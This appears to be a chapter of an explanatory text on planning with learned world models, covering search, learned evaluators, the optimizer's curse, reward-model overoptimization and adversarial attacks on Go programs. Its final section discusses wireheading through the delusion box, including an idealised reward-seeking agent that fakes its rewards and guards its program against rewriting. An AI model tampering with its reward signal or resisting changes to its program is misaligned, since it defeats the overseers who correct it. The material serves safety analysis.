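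After searching, MuZero picks a move according to how often the search visited it. The search tends to visit moves with higher average values more often, so the visit counts summarise the whole search. The policy network learns to imitate these counts. In video games, the value network learns from observed rewards plus the search's value estimate several steps later.

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had a simulator with the exact rules and used the true result when its search reached the end of a game. MuZero uses its own value estimate even there, yet it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, the learned model also continued to work well in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. In the Atari games, search helped much less, and its benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute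 to a less accurate world model.

### Training inside the model

Dreamer uses imagined futures during training instead of at decision time. Its world model generates rollouts, a learned reward model scores them, and the agent uses the results to improve its policy. The usual method is actor-critic learning, where the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. If an action turns out better in the rollout than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. After training, the agent only has to run its policy.

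*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, the latest version of Dreamer that *Reinforcement Learning* covers. The world model first learns from 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, which include their keyboard and mouse actions but no rewards. The agent then learns a reward model for Minecraft tasks and a starting policy that imitates the players. Finally, it practises inside the world model without any more real data. The world model is accurate enough for this, though slower to run than those of earlier Dreamers.

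If engineers fix errors in TD-MPC2's value network, the fix takes effect at its next decision. Dreamer's policy learned from its critic's scores during training, so fixing the critic changes no decisions until the policy is trained again.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out how far the imagined return of a policy can differ from its real return. Let e be the largest error of the reward model and d the largest error of a one-step prediction. A, B and C measure how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action respond to small changes in their inputs. Then

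gap ≤ e / (1 − γ) + d × γB(1 + C) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γA(1 + C))]

The first term adds up the reward error over all future steps. The second is more complicated because a wrong prediction changes the next state, which changes the next action and reward, and so on. With γ at 0.9, A at 0.5, and B and C at 1, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10 and the prediction error by 180. Lowering A to 0.25 reduces the second factor to about 33. If two world models are equally accurate, the one in which small differences die out is therefore much safer to train in.

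The result holds only if γA(1 + C) is below 1, so it doesn't cover situations where small differences grow quickly. In 525 simulated test cases, the gap never exceeded the limit, but the limit was typically about 65 times the actual gap. The result shows what makes errors grow, but it is of little use for predicting the size of the gap.

Timor and colleagues prove that random reward errors that average out to zero make training noisier without biasing it, and more rollouts reduce the noise. But a reward model that consistently overrates certain actions pushes the policy towards them, however many rollouts the agent generates.

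### Measuring the distance to a goal

TD-MPC2, MuZero and Dreamer all learn from rewards. A planner can do without them if someone shows it what the result should look like. It encodes a picture of the goal as a latent state, predicts the latent state that each plan would lead to, and computes

cost = distance between the predicted state and the goal state

The plan with the lowest cost wins. This is a simple way to fill the cost module in LeCun's architecture.

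V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts of each clip in its latent space, so it didn't need to reconstruct every pixel. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that 62 hours of unlabelled robot video were then enough to turn it into V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model whose predictions depend on the robot's actions. Robots with this model could grasp and move objects in unfamiliar surroundings by planning towards subgoals. *World Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the robot arms needed no training or reward for the specific task.

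Distance is a cruder score than value because it measures resemblance to the goal and ignores what the robot still has to do. Suppose the kitchen robot is holding a plate in front of the right cupboard, but the door is shut and the robot needs its gripper to open it. It has to put the plate down first, which moves the plate further from its goal position. A planner that minimises distance and looks only a few steps ahead will tend to keep the plate in the gripper. A good value function would rate the state with the plate on the counter and the door open as progress. Subgoals can also guide the planner through these steps, but someone has to supply them to V-JEPA 2-AC.

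The score also depends on which details the encoder captures. If a cracked cup and an intact one have the same latent state, they are equally far from the goal. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the planner's abilities depend on the information in its latent space. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents like TD-MPC2 could use the distance to a goal as a reward, which would let a value function estimate the rewards that come after the rollout ends. They consider large-scale training on such rewards an open problem.

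### Language agents that score what comes next

A language agent acts by writing text, and its world model can also make predictions in text. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. A typical task is to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it finishes within 40 steps and 0 otherwise. Rewards are not discounted, so the value of a situation is the probability that the agent will succeed from there.

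The agent's policy was a small language model that proposed four actions at each step. Gao and colleagues kept the policy fixed and compared ways to choose among those actions. In one version, the world model predicted what the agent would read after each action, and a critic estimated the chance of success from the predicted situation.

| How the agent chose | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A single proposal, with no comparison | 54.4% |
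| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9% |
| An action that finishes the task at once, otherwise majority vote | 59.5% |
| Critic's score, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic's score, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's score, with the real next situation | 70.4% |

The researchers tried each action in a copy of the environment to get the real next situation. Even with this information, the critic put only 57% of 195 pairs of actions in the right order, when guessing would achieve 50%. It was right on 71% of the quarter of pairs where its two scores differed most, and on 11 of the 12 pairs where one action had led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none.

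Such a critic can raise success from 56.9% to 70.4% partly because many of the choices hardly matter, so mistakes about them do little harm. The typical difference between the critic's two scores was under one percentage point. The critic is most accurate when the choice matters a lot, and the agent can benefit from it at every step. The 57% figure may also slightly understate the critic's accuracy. Gao and colleagues estimated each action's true chance of success from only three continuations, so some of the orderings they treated as correct are probably wrong.

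The training method, WM-PPO, trains the agent on the same comparisons. It extends PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that normally learns only from the actions an agent has carried out. WM-PPO also scores the proposals that the agent didn't carry out, makes the preferred one more likely, and trains the critic on the average score. To check whether the comparisons are reliable, the agent sometimes returns to an earlier step, takes a different action and plays on to the end. WM-PPO gives more weight to comparisons with a large difference in score if earlier comparisons with differences of that size have predicted real results well. After training, the policy chooses actions on its own.

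Starting from a policy with a 27.0% success rate, PPO reached 63.5% on ALFWorld and WM-PPO reached 87.5% with about as many real steps. On ScienceWorld, a harder simulation of school science tasks, PPO reached 39.3% and WM-PPO reached 52.9%. In one of these tasks, the agent must select something non-living and then move it into a box. If it selects the air, the simulation continues normally, but air can't go into the box. The critics gave this choice a value between 0.03 and 0.34, and gave walking to the hallway between 0.54 and 0.80. None of 24 real continuations succeeded after the agent selected air, while 19 of 24 succeeded after it went to the hallway.

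The comparison with PPO favours WM-PPO in some respects. Several refined versions of PPO reached 85% to 87% on ALFWorld without a world model, although the best of them reached only 46.5% on ScienceWorld. Plain PPO with about 50% more real steps reached 83.1% on ALFWorld. WM-PPO also used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO, so it makes most sense when real steps are slow or expensive.

Agents trained with a world model may improve for reasons other than better predictions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained agents by rewarding them for predicting the next observation. In one condition, they replaced the correct observation with one from a different step. In another, they set the reward by coin toss. Success per attempt on ALFWorld rose from 11.5% before training to 37.3% with correct observations, 34.6% with wrong ones and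 30.4% with random rewards. The agents trained on wrong observations had become much worse at prediction. All the trained agents considered more alternatives and got stuck in loops less often, which may explain much of the gain.

WM-PPO instead uses its predictions to compare specific actions, and one of its tests addresses this worry. Gao and colleagues trained a policy for a single round on comparisons from the world model and critic, with no task reward, and success rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. The same amount of training on majority votes left success at 56.9%, so in this case it mattered which action the training favoured.

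### Choosing without predicting

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, ask whether an agent needs to predict outcomes in order to score its options. They study agents that write machine-learning programs, run them, and keep improving the best one. A run can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to imagine how two programs would perform, and run only the likely winner. Lee and colleagues propose a **World Reward Model** instead, which reads the task and both programs and directly outputs the probability that each would win.

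The paper's main theorem compares the two approaches when both have the same inputs. Suppose that, given everything the agent can read, program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. An ideal direct selector always chooses A and is right 70% of the time. A perfect world model that imagines one run of each program and picks the winner will choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it imagines many runs and chooses the more frequent winner, its accuracy can approach 70% but not exceed it, because the imagined runs come entirely from the inputs and contain no new evidence about the real ones. More reasoning or a bigger model wouldn't add such evidence, but running the programs on a small part of the data would.

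The same theorem holds for the average reward, which can favour a different program. If program A always scores 0.6 and program B scores 0.61 with 51% probability and 0 otherwise, B wins more often but averages only about 0.31.

Another theorem shows how errors add up when an agent predicts first and evaluates afterwards. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a run consists of H stages. If s is the largest error in the predicted probabilities at any one stage and e is the largest error of the evaluator, then

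error of the score ≤ Hs + e

With five stages, an s of 0.02 and an e of 0.05, a score can be off by up to 0.15. Two candidates' scores can be wrong in opposite directions, so the candidate with the higher score can be up to 0.30 worse than the best one. If the best candidate leads by more than that, the agent still picks it. A direct selector has no simulation term, but it has its own error, and the theorem doesn't show that this error is smaller than Hs + e. Learning to predict a long program's score in one step could be harder than learning the separate stages.

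Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which a world model picks the worse option every time. Two programs each produce a log with one entry that records success and ten irrelevant entries. Program A succeeds 80% of the time and B 30%. The irrelevant entries are positive 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. The world model is so simple that it has to use one probability for all eleven entries in a program's log. The probability that makes the logs most likely is the average across the entries, about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so the model always chooses B, even with a perfect evaluator. A model that could give the success entry its own probability would avoid the mistake. The example is artificial, but it shows how training can reward a model for predicting most of a log well even if it predicts the success entry badly.

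The practical test used ForeCritic, a World Reward Model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general language models. Like the critic in WM-PPO, ForeCritic was more reliable when it was more confident. It was right 95% of the time in the 38% of pairs where it gave its pick a probability above 0.9.

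This comparison is a weak test of the argument against prediction. ForeCritic had trained on real results from all 26 tasks in the test, and the general models hadn't. Before that training, the same network also chose directly, but it was right only 54.5% of the time. The improvement came from training on real results, which a world model could also learn from. Lee and colleagues didn't train a world model on the same data, though they say they would have liked to run a matched comparison of training signals. Some programs also appeared in both training and test pairs. When both programs in a pair were new, ForeCritic's accuracy was 71.5%.

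Two agents that normally run every program finished their tasks 4.4 and 7.5 times faster when ForeCritic replaced those runs during the search, and their average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals. A third agent already used a language model as judge. Replacing that judge with ForeCritic made the agent 4.7 times faster and raised its score from 0.527 to 0.607. A selector that was right only 56% of the time lowered the scores of all three agents. Each agent attempted each of ten tasks only once, so small differences in these scores mean little.

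### Why a prediction can still help

Both papers are preprints that report the researchers' own tests, so other groups may get different numbers. Their claims are compatible. The theorem is about ideal decision rules with the same information. Lee and colleagues say that it doesn't compare networks of the same size, and that reasoning before a decision can bring a limited system closer to the ideal.

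In Go, the position and the rules determine the best move, so an ideal player would gain nothing from searching. MuZero is far from ideal, and searching helps it a great deal because the search finds consequences of the position that its networks can't compute in one pass.

The critic in WM-PPO scores situations, so it can't compare four actions until the world model predicts where each would lead. The world model also learns from every step the agent takes, including the steps of failed attempts, while a network that scores actions directly learns only from the final results. The theorem doesn't cover how much either network can learn from limited experience.

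Gao and colleagues also tested Q-PPO, which scores each action directly, without predicting what follows. It otherwise matches a version of WM-PPO that uses the comparisons only to train the policy. Q-PPO reached 84.4% on ALFWorld and 46.1% on ScienceWorld, compared with 88.4% and 47.2% for that version of WM-PPO. Q-PPO's ALFWorld results varied widely between its three runs. These results suggest that prediction helps, but that much of the benefit comes from scoring the untried actions, with or without prediction.

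The theorem does explain why the critic did better with real situations than with predicted ones. When the next observation followed from what the agent had already seen, the world model predicted it exactly 99.7% of the time. When the action revealed new objects, such as by opening a drawer, the prediction was exactly right only 26% of the time. Removing newly revealed objects from the real observations cut success from 70.4% to 59.1%. Some of that drop may have come from full drawers looking empty to the critic. But the contents of a closed drawer are new evidence in the theorem's sense, and the agent can get that evidence only by opening the drawer.

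## Why searching for high scores finds the scorer's mistakes

An evaluator can be right on average and still overrate most of the plans an agent carries out. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to find one that the evaluator badly overrates.

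### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) study a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors would average to zero over many repetitions. But the estimate for the chosen option is still too high on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate W and the option with the highest true value B (they may be the same option). Then

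estimate(W) − true(W) ≥ estimate(W) − true(B) ≥ estimate(B) − true(B)

The first inequality holds because B is truly at least as good as W, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than W. The last expression is the error for B, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The error for W therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

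| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler give the figures for up to ten options. The other figures follow from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which approximates the overestimate for n options as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The overestimate grows slowly with n, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper limit.

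Errors on similar plans are often similar, which makes the overestimate smaller. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate is overrated by half a point on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chosen option is overrated as often as it is underrated, so the average error is zero.

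The overestimate also shrinks as the gaps between the options' true values grow. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected figures for an example with three options. If each option is 1 point better than the next, the highest-scoring option is overrated by 0.54 on average and is the best one 73% of the time. With gaps of 3 points, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

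Overrating the winner is different from choosing the wrong option. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option someone selects, not on its estimated value. If all the options are equally good, the decision-maker ends up disappointed but couldn't have chosen better.

Larger searches can lead to worse choices when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the kitchen robot knows that the careful plan is worth exactly 8.1. It can carry out the hurried plan in many slightly different ways, each truly worth 7.65, and the evaluator's errors on these variants are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the robot considers one hurried variant, it wrongly chooses that variant over the careful plan about 18% of the time. With ten variants, it wrongly chooses a hurried one about 87% of the time, and with 100 it almost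 always does.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives

corrected score = prior average + s × (estimate − prior average)

where s is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Suppose the robot believes that hurried plans are worth 7.65 on average and that their true values vary as much as the evaluator's errors. Then s is one half, and a score of 8.4 shrinks to about 8.0, which is below the careful plan's 8.1.

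The correction removes the curse if the prior is right, but finding the right prior is the hard part, as Ben-Haim and several commenters on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* point out. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged if every option has the same prior and the same error size. To improve the choice, the agent has to know something that distinguishes the options, such as which scores are less reliable.

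### How learned values pass the error on

A planner selects the highest-scoring option once per decision. Training a value function with the Bellman equation for the best policy repeats this selection in every state, because the training target includes the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

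Suppose that every action in every state is really worth 0, that there are ten actions, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate in the next state averages 1.54. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the current state is then too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4. Once all the estimates have risen by 1.4, the next target is too high by 0.9 × (1.4 + 1.54), or about 2.6. The overestimate b stops growing when

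b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54)

which gives b ≈ 13.9, nine times the original 1.54. The calculation assumes that the random errors never get smaller, whereas experience normally reduces them.

TD-MPC2's training target uses an action from a policy trained to choose highly valued actions instead of an explicit maximum, but the effect is similar. An agent can discover that it overrates an action by taking it and getting less than predicted, so the most persistent errors tend to involve actions that the agent evaluates but rarely takes.

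### When a few errors are enormous

If all the errors are of ordinary size, a larger search still finds better plans, even though it overrates them more. Even a few enormous errors can change this. Suppose the plans' true values and the evaluator's errors both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the highest-scoring plan's score is then real and half is error. Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 instead has an error between 100 and 1,000 points, regardless of how good the plan is.

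| Plans compared | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Winner's true value, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A search through 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of including at least one whose score is far too high. The search always picks such a plan, though on average it is about as good as a plan picked at random. Someone who saw only the scores would think the larger search worked far better.

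Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of a language model's answers people would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller ones. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, but those given by the gold model rose and then fell.

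When the language model generated many answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and d is the square root of the **KL divergence**, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d). The gold score rose higher when the reward model was larger. These results describe how well one model approximates another, so they don't directly show when people would start to dislike the answers.

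A common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that how well this works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the errors are light-tailed (large ones become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution) and independent of the true value, optimising with the penalty improves the answers. If the errors are heavy-tailed, policies can score arbitrarily high even with the penalty while giving answers hardly better than the original model's.

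A small change in behaviour can exploit a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, and otherwise answers as before, raises its average score by about 100 points. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08, so a moderate KL penalty won't prevent the change.

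The same paper found that the errors of existing reward models were consistent with light tails. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty could fail with other rewards, not that it fails for those models.

Learned evaluators are especially likely to make large errors on inputs unlike their training data, because no training example has corrected them there. Search can also increase the share of plans with such errors. In the table, one plan in 1,000 had a huge error no matter how many plans the agent compared. But TD-MPC2's planner generates each new round of plans near the best ones so far. If a plan scores well because it leads to an unfamiliar state that the value function overrates, the next round will contain more plans like it.

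### Search can hurt an agent with an accurate model

Chang and colleagues separate two ways in which search can fail. One is the chain example, in which the agent may never generate the one plan that works. With A actions, n steps and m random plans, its chance of finding that plan is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

This formula gives the earlier figures of 0.63 for three steps and one in ten million for ten. These figures involve no overestimation, because the value function is perfect.

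The other failure appeared when Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without searching. MR.Q learns to predict the next state, but only because this helps it form a useful internal representation. The failure occurred even though MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, and more accurate on most tasks.

They ran the agents on Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections of simulated bodies to control, and on HumanoidBench, where the body is a humanoid robot with or without hands. Gym scores are scaled so that an older algorithm scores 1.

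| Agent | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding search cut MR.Q's Gym score by more than half. In a closer comparison of 17 tasks from Gym and the Control Suite, search helped MR.Q on only one, which involves controlling a four-legged body called Ant. But on HumanoidBench with hands, adding search in the same simple way raised the score from 0.31 to 0.38.

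Chang and colleagues trace most of the harm to a mismatch in training. Search chooses the agent's actions, so the data show the results of those actions. But the value function's training target is computed as if the policy network chose the next action. The policy network often chooses a different action than search does, so the value function must estimate the results of actions that the agent seldom tried. Some of these estimates are too high, and training carries the errors into the estimates for earlier states.

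The measurements fit this explanation. Adding search to MR.Q made its values too high in nearly every environment, and the overestimate was smallest in Ant. TD-MPC2's values were generally less inflated, but still much too high on the tasks where it did better without search. This correlation doesn't rule out other causes.

The training target could also use search, so that it matched the agent's behaviour. But each example in a training batch would then need its own search, which means 256 searches per batch with the usual settings. Training the policy network to imitate the search takes less compute, but the target is unstable because the actions that search selects change quickly during training.

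MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses the lowest estimate, both in the training target and at the end of each imagined plan. This greatly reduced the overestimation. When Chang and colleagues used two value functions instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Twenty worked about as well as ten. Using the lowest of ten estimates in TD-MPC2 also raised its average score on all four benchmarks, although the gain on Gym was small enough that it could be due to chance.

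The case for search is weaker than the case for pessimism. On Gym, MRS.Q scored 1.54, only slightly higher than the 1.46 MR.Q scored without search, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q still did slightly worse than MR.Q without search. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered its score there by only 0.04, so most of its improvement over MR.Q with search seems to come from other changes, such as a different way of normalising latent states. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation is less of a problem on these tasks because they give frequent, smooth rewards and don't end early. MRS.Q's clearest gain is on HumanoidBench with hands, where it scored 0.58.

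### Go programs that misjudge a ring of stones

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than any human player in normal games. Like AlphaZero, it plays against itself to train a network that evaluates positions, and uses that network to guide a tree search. It has the exact rules of Go, so its world model makes no prediction errors. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that it still loses to an otherwise weak opponent trained to exploit it.

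The opponent gets KataGo to form a cyclic group, a ring of stones around some of the opponent's stones. KataGo underestimates how vulnerable the ring is and doesn't protect it in time, so the opponent captures the whole group. A Go expert among the researchers learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

More search doesn't reliably prevent the mistake about the ring, because the evaluations along a line of play can all contain it. KataGo is already superhuman with 64 simulations per move, but the original attacker won 97% of its games against a version that used 4,096. A stronger attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million.

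Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added cyclic positions to its training data. The improved program reliably beat the original attacker, but the researchers then trained new attackers. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, again with 4,096 simulations per move. Another won 91% against it at 512 simulations with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. A third attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

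The second defence was to train KataGo and its attacker in turn, each against the latest version of the other, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the last attacker still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker from outside these rounds, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final KataGo, won 81% at 512 simulations. It also used a ring, but a longer one. Human players find these variants about equally easy to counter.

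For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. The new program played at a professional level but still lost to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional architecture is probably not the cause of the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes.

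The experiments show that a value function can be excellent in ordinary positions and still have serious errors that neither deep search nor extra training on known examples removes. We can't infer from them how often a planner will find a similar mistake by itself, because the attackers had advantages that an agent's own search normally lacks. They trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network as often as they liked. They were also trying to win real games, while a planner's search only looks for high scores.

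### What the remedies give up

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, concludes from this problem that agents shouldn't aim for high scores at all. More common remedies still let the agent search for high scores but limit how much it relies on them.

MRS.Q's pessimistic ensemble method works best when the value functions give different scores to exactly those plans that one of them overrates. If ten estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest is too low by 1.54 on average. Using the lowest estimate reduces the score only slightly on familiar plans, where the estimates are close together.

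The agent will therefore reject some good plans because they are unfamiliar. Suppose the careful plan is worth 8.1, but the kitchen robot has rarely tried it and its ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest will be about 7.3, so the robot will choose a familiar hurried plan worth 7.65. MRS.Q also needs considerably more computing power than MR.Q because it uses ten value functions and runs a search.

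An ensemble fails when its members share an error. Each estimate can be written as

estimate = true value + shared error + own error

Taking the lowest estimate counteracts only the last term. If ten value functions share an error of +5 and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is still about 3.5 too high. The shared error moves all ten estimates equally, so measuring how much they disagree doesn't reveal it.

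Members of an ensemble are likely to share errors when they learn from the same data. MRS.Q's ten value functions all learn from the same target, so a target that is too high raises all their estimates. Using different kinds of network may not prevent shared errors. The convolutional network and the vision transformer both misjudged cyclic groups in Go, so taking the lower of their evaluations might still have overrated many of those positions.

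**Penalties for unfamiliar states.** An agent can subtract a penalty wherever its world model is uncertain, instead of using the lowest value. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that measure this uncertainty by training several networks to predict the next state and comparing their predictions. A large disagreement lowers the imagined reward, which discourages the policy from exploiting the world model's mistakes. Like a pessimistic ensemble, this measure misses mistakes that all the networks share.

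The penalty also stops the agent from learning about the states it avoids. This matters if an unexpected push or a faulty sensor reading later puts a robot in one of them. Chen and colleagues' method, RECON, therefore uses two policies. The penalty applies to the main policy, while an explorer gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states from which the main policy could probably recover. In a 500-step training episode, the explorer controls 150 steps and the main policy controls the rest. After training, the agent uses only the main policy.

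RECON imitates expert demonstrations instead of maximising a given reward, and Chen and colleagues report that it learns from fewer steps in the real environment than earlier methods. But it uses some of those steps to explore, and it relies on the world model to judge whether the explorer can recover. If the model is wrong about an unfamiliar state, the explorer may end up somewhere it can't recover from.

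MRS.Q, like TD-MPC2, predicts only three steps ahead. This limits prediction errors, but it makes the score depend more on the value function, so its overestimates can do more damage. The risk is greatest in states the agent has rarely visited.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent should pick at random from the high-scoring plans instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The agent starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those people would typically propose, ranks them by score, and samples from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it samples from the top 10%.

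A quantilizer limits the damage from scoring errors because it makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If 1 in 1,000 plans from the base distribution is disastrous, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 picks a disastrous plan at most 1% of the time, however badly the evaluator overrates it. This limit holds even if the agent doesn't know which scores are wrong.

In the earlier example with rare huge errors, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of plans gets an average true value of about 1.2, while a search for the best of 10,000 plans gets almost nothing. But a search for the best of 100 plans averages 1.6, so the quantilizer gives up some performance to protect against huge errors. Sampling from the top 1% would raise its average to about 1.7, but sampling from the top 0.1% would pick only plans with huge errors. Choosing q therefore requires some idea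 of how common the worst errors are.

The protection also depends on the base distribution. If disastrous plans are common in it, limiting them to ten times their usual frequency helps little, and if it contains no excellent plans, the quantilizer can't find any. The risk also grows with repeated decisions. A 1% risk per decision, if independent each time, gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions.

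## What the score is computed from: signals, observations or the modelled world

An evaluator can only score the information it receives. The kitchen robot's designers care about the table, but the robot has no direct access to it. The robot could receive a reward signal from another device, apply its own scoring rule to camera images, or estimate where the dishes are and score the estimate. These methods agree on most evenings, but they can give different scores if the robot can interfere with its inputs, for example by taping a photograph of a clear table over its camera.

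*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by what their utility function takes as input: the state of the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states or its actions. An agent that values observations might build itself a perfect virtual reality, and one that values actions might only want to twitch. Designers usually want an agent that values states of the environment, but the agent knows those states only through its observations.

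### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what different agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. The **delusion box**, any mechanism that lets an agent do this, runs a program on each observation before the agent receives it. One part of each action affects the surroundings, and the other supplies the box's program. At first the program leaves observations unchanged.

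The idea resembles a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains, and neglected food to keep pressing. Researchers often call such behaviour wireheading.

Ring and Orseau compared four variants of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI. The variants differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to later steps.

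The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to output 1 every time. It first has to learn that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

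P > 1 / (2 − r)

Before it switches, the agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists if r is 0.5, and about 91% sure if r is 0.9. Exploration can make it that sure, so earning high rewards honestly only delays the switch.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single point when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the point halves in value with each step of delay. The box can show the agent the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that series takes two steps and really reaching the goal takes five, the agent prefers the box as soon as it thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that the box exists.

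The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real environment sometimes surprises it, so it programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Observations that it programs itself using the box tell it nothing new about its surroundings, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They give arguments rather than full proofs, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But the agent values only knowledge, so a kitchen robot with this goal would study the dishes and might never clear them.

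The reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still see threats. It also has a reason to guard against them, because the fake rewards stop if someone rewrites its program. Ring and Orseau analyse a simplified case in which the agent either keeps its program or turns into a passive one that gets no reward. The best reward-seeking agent in this case behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe, so they can no longer see threats.

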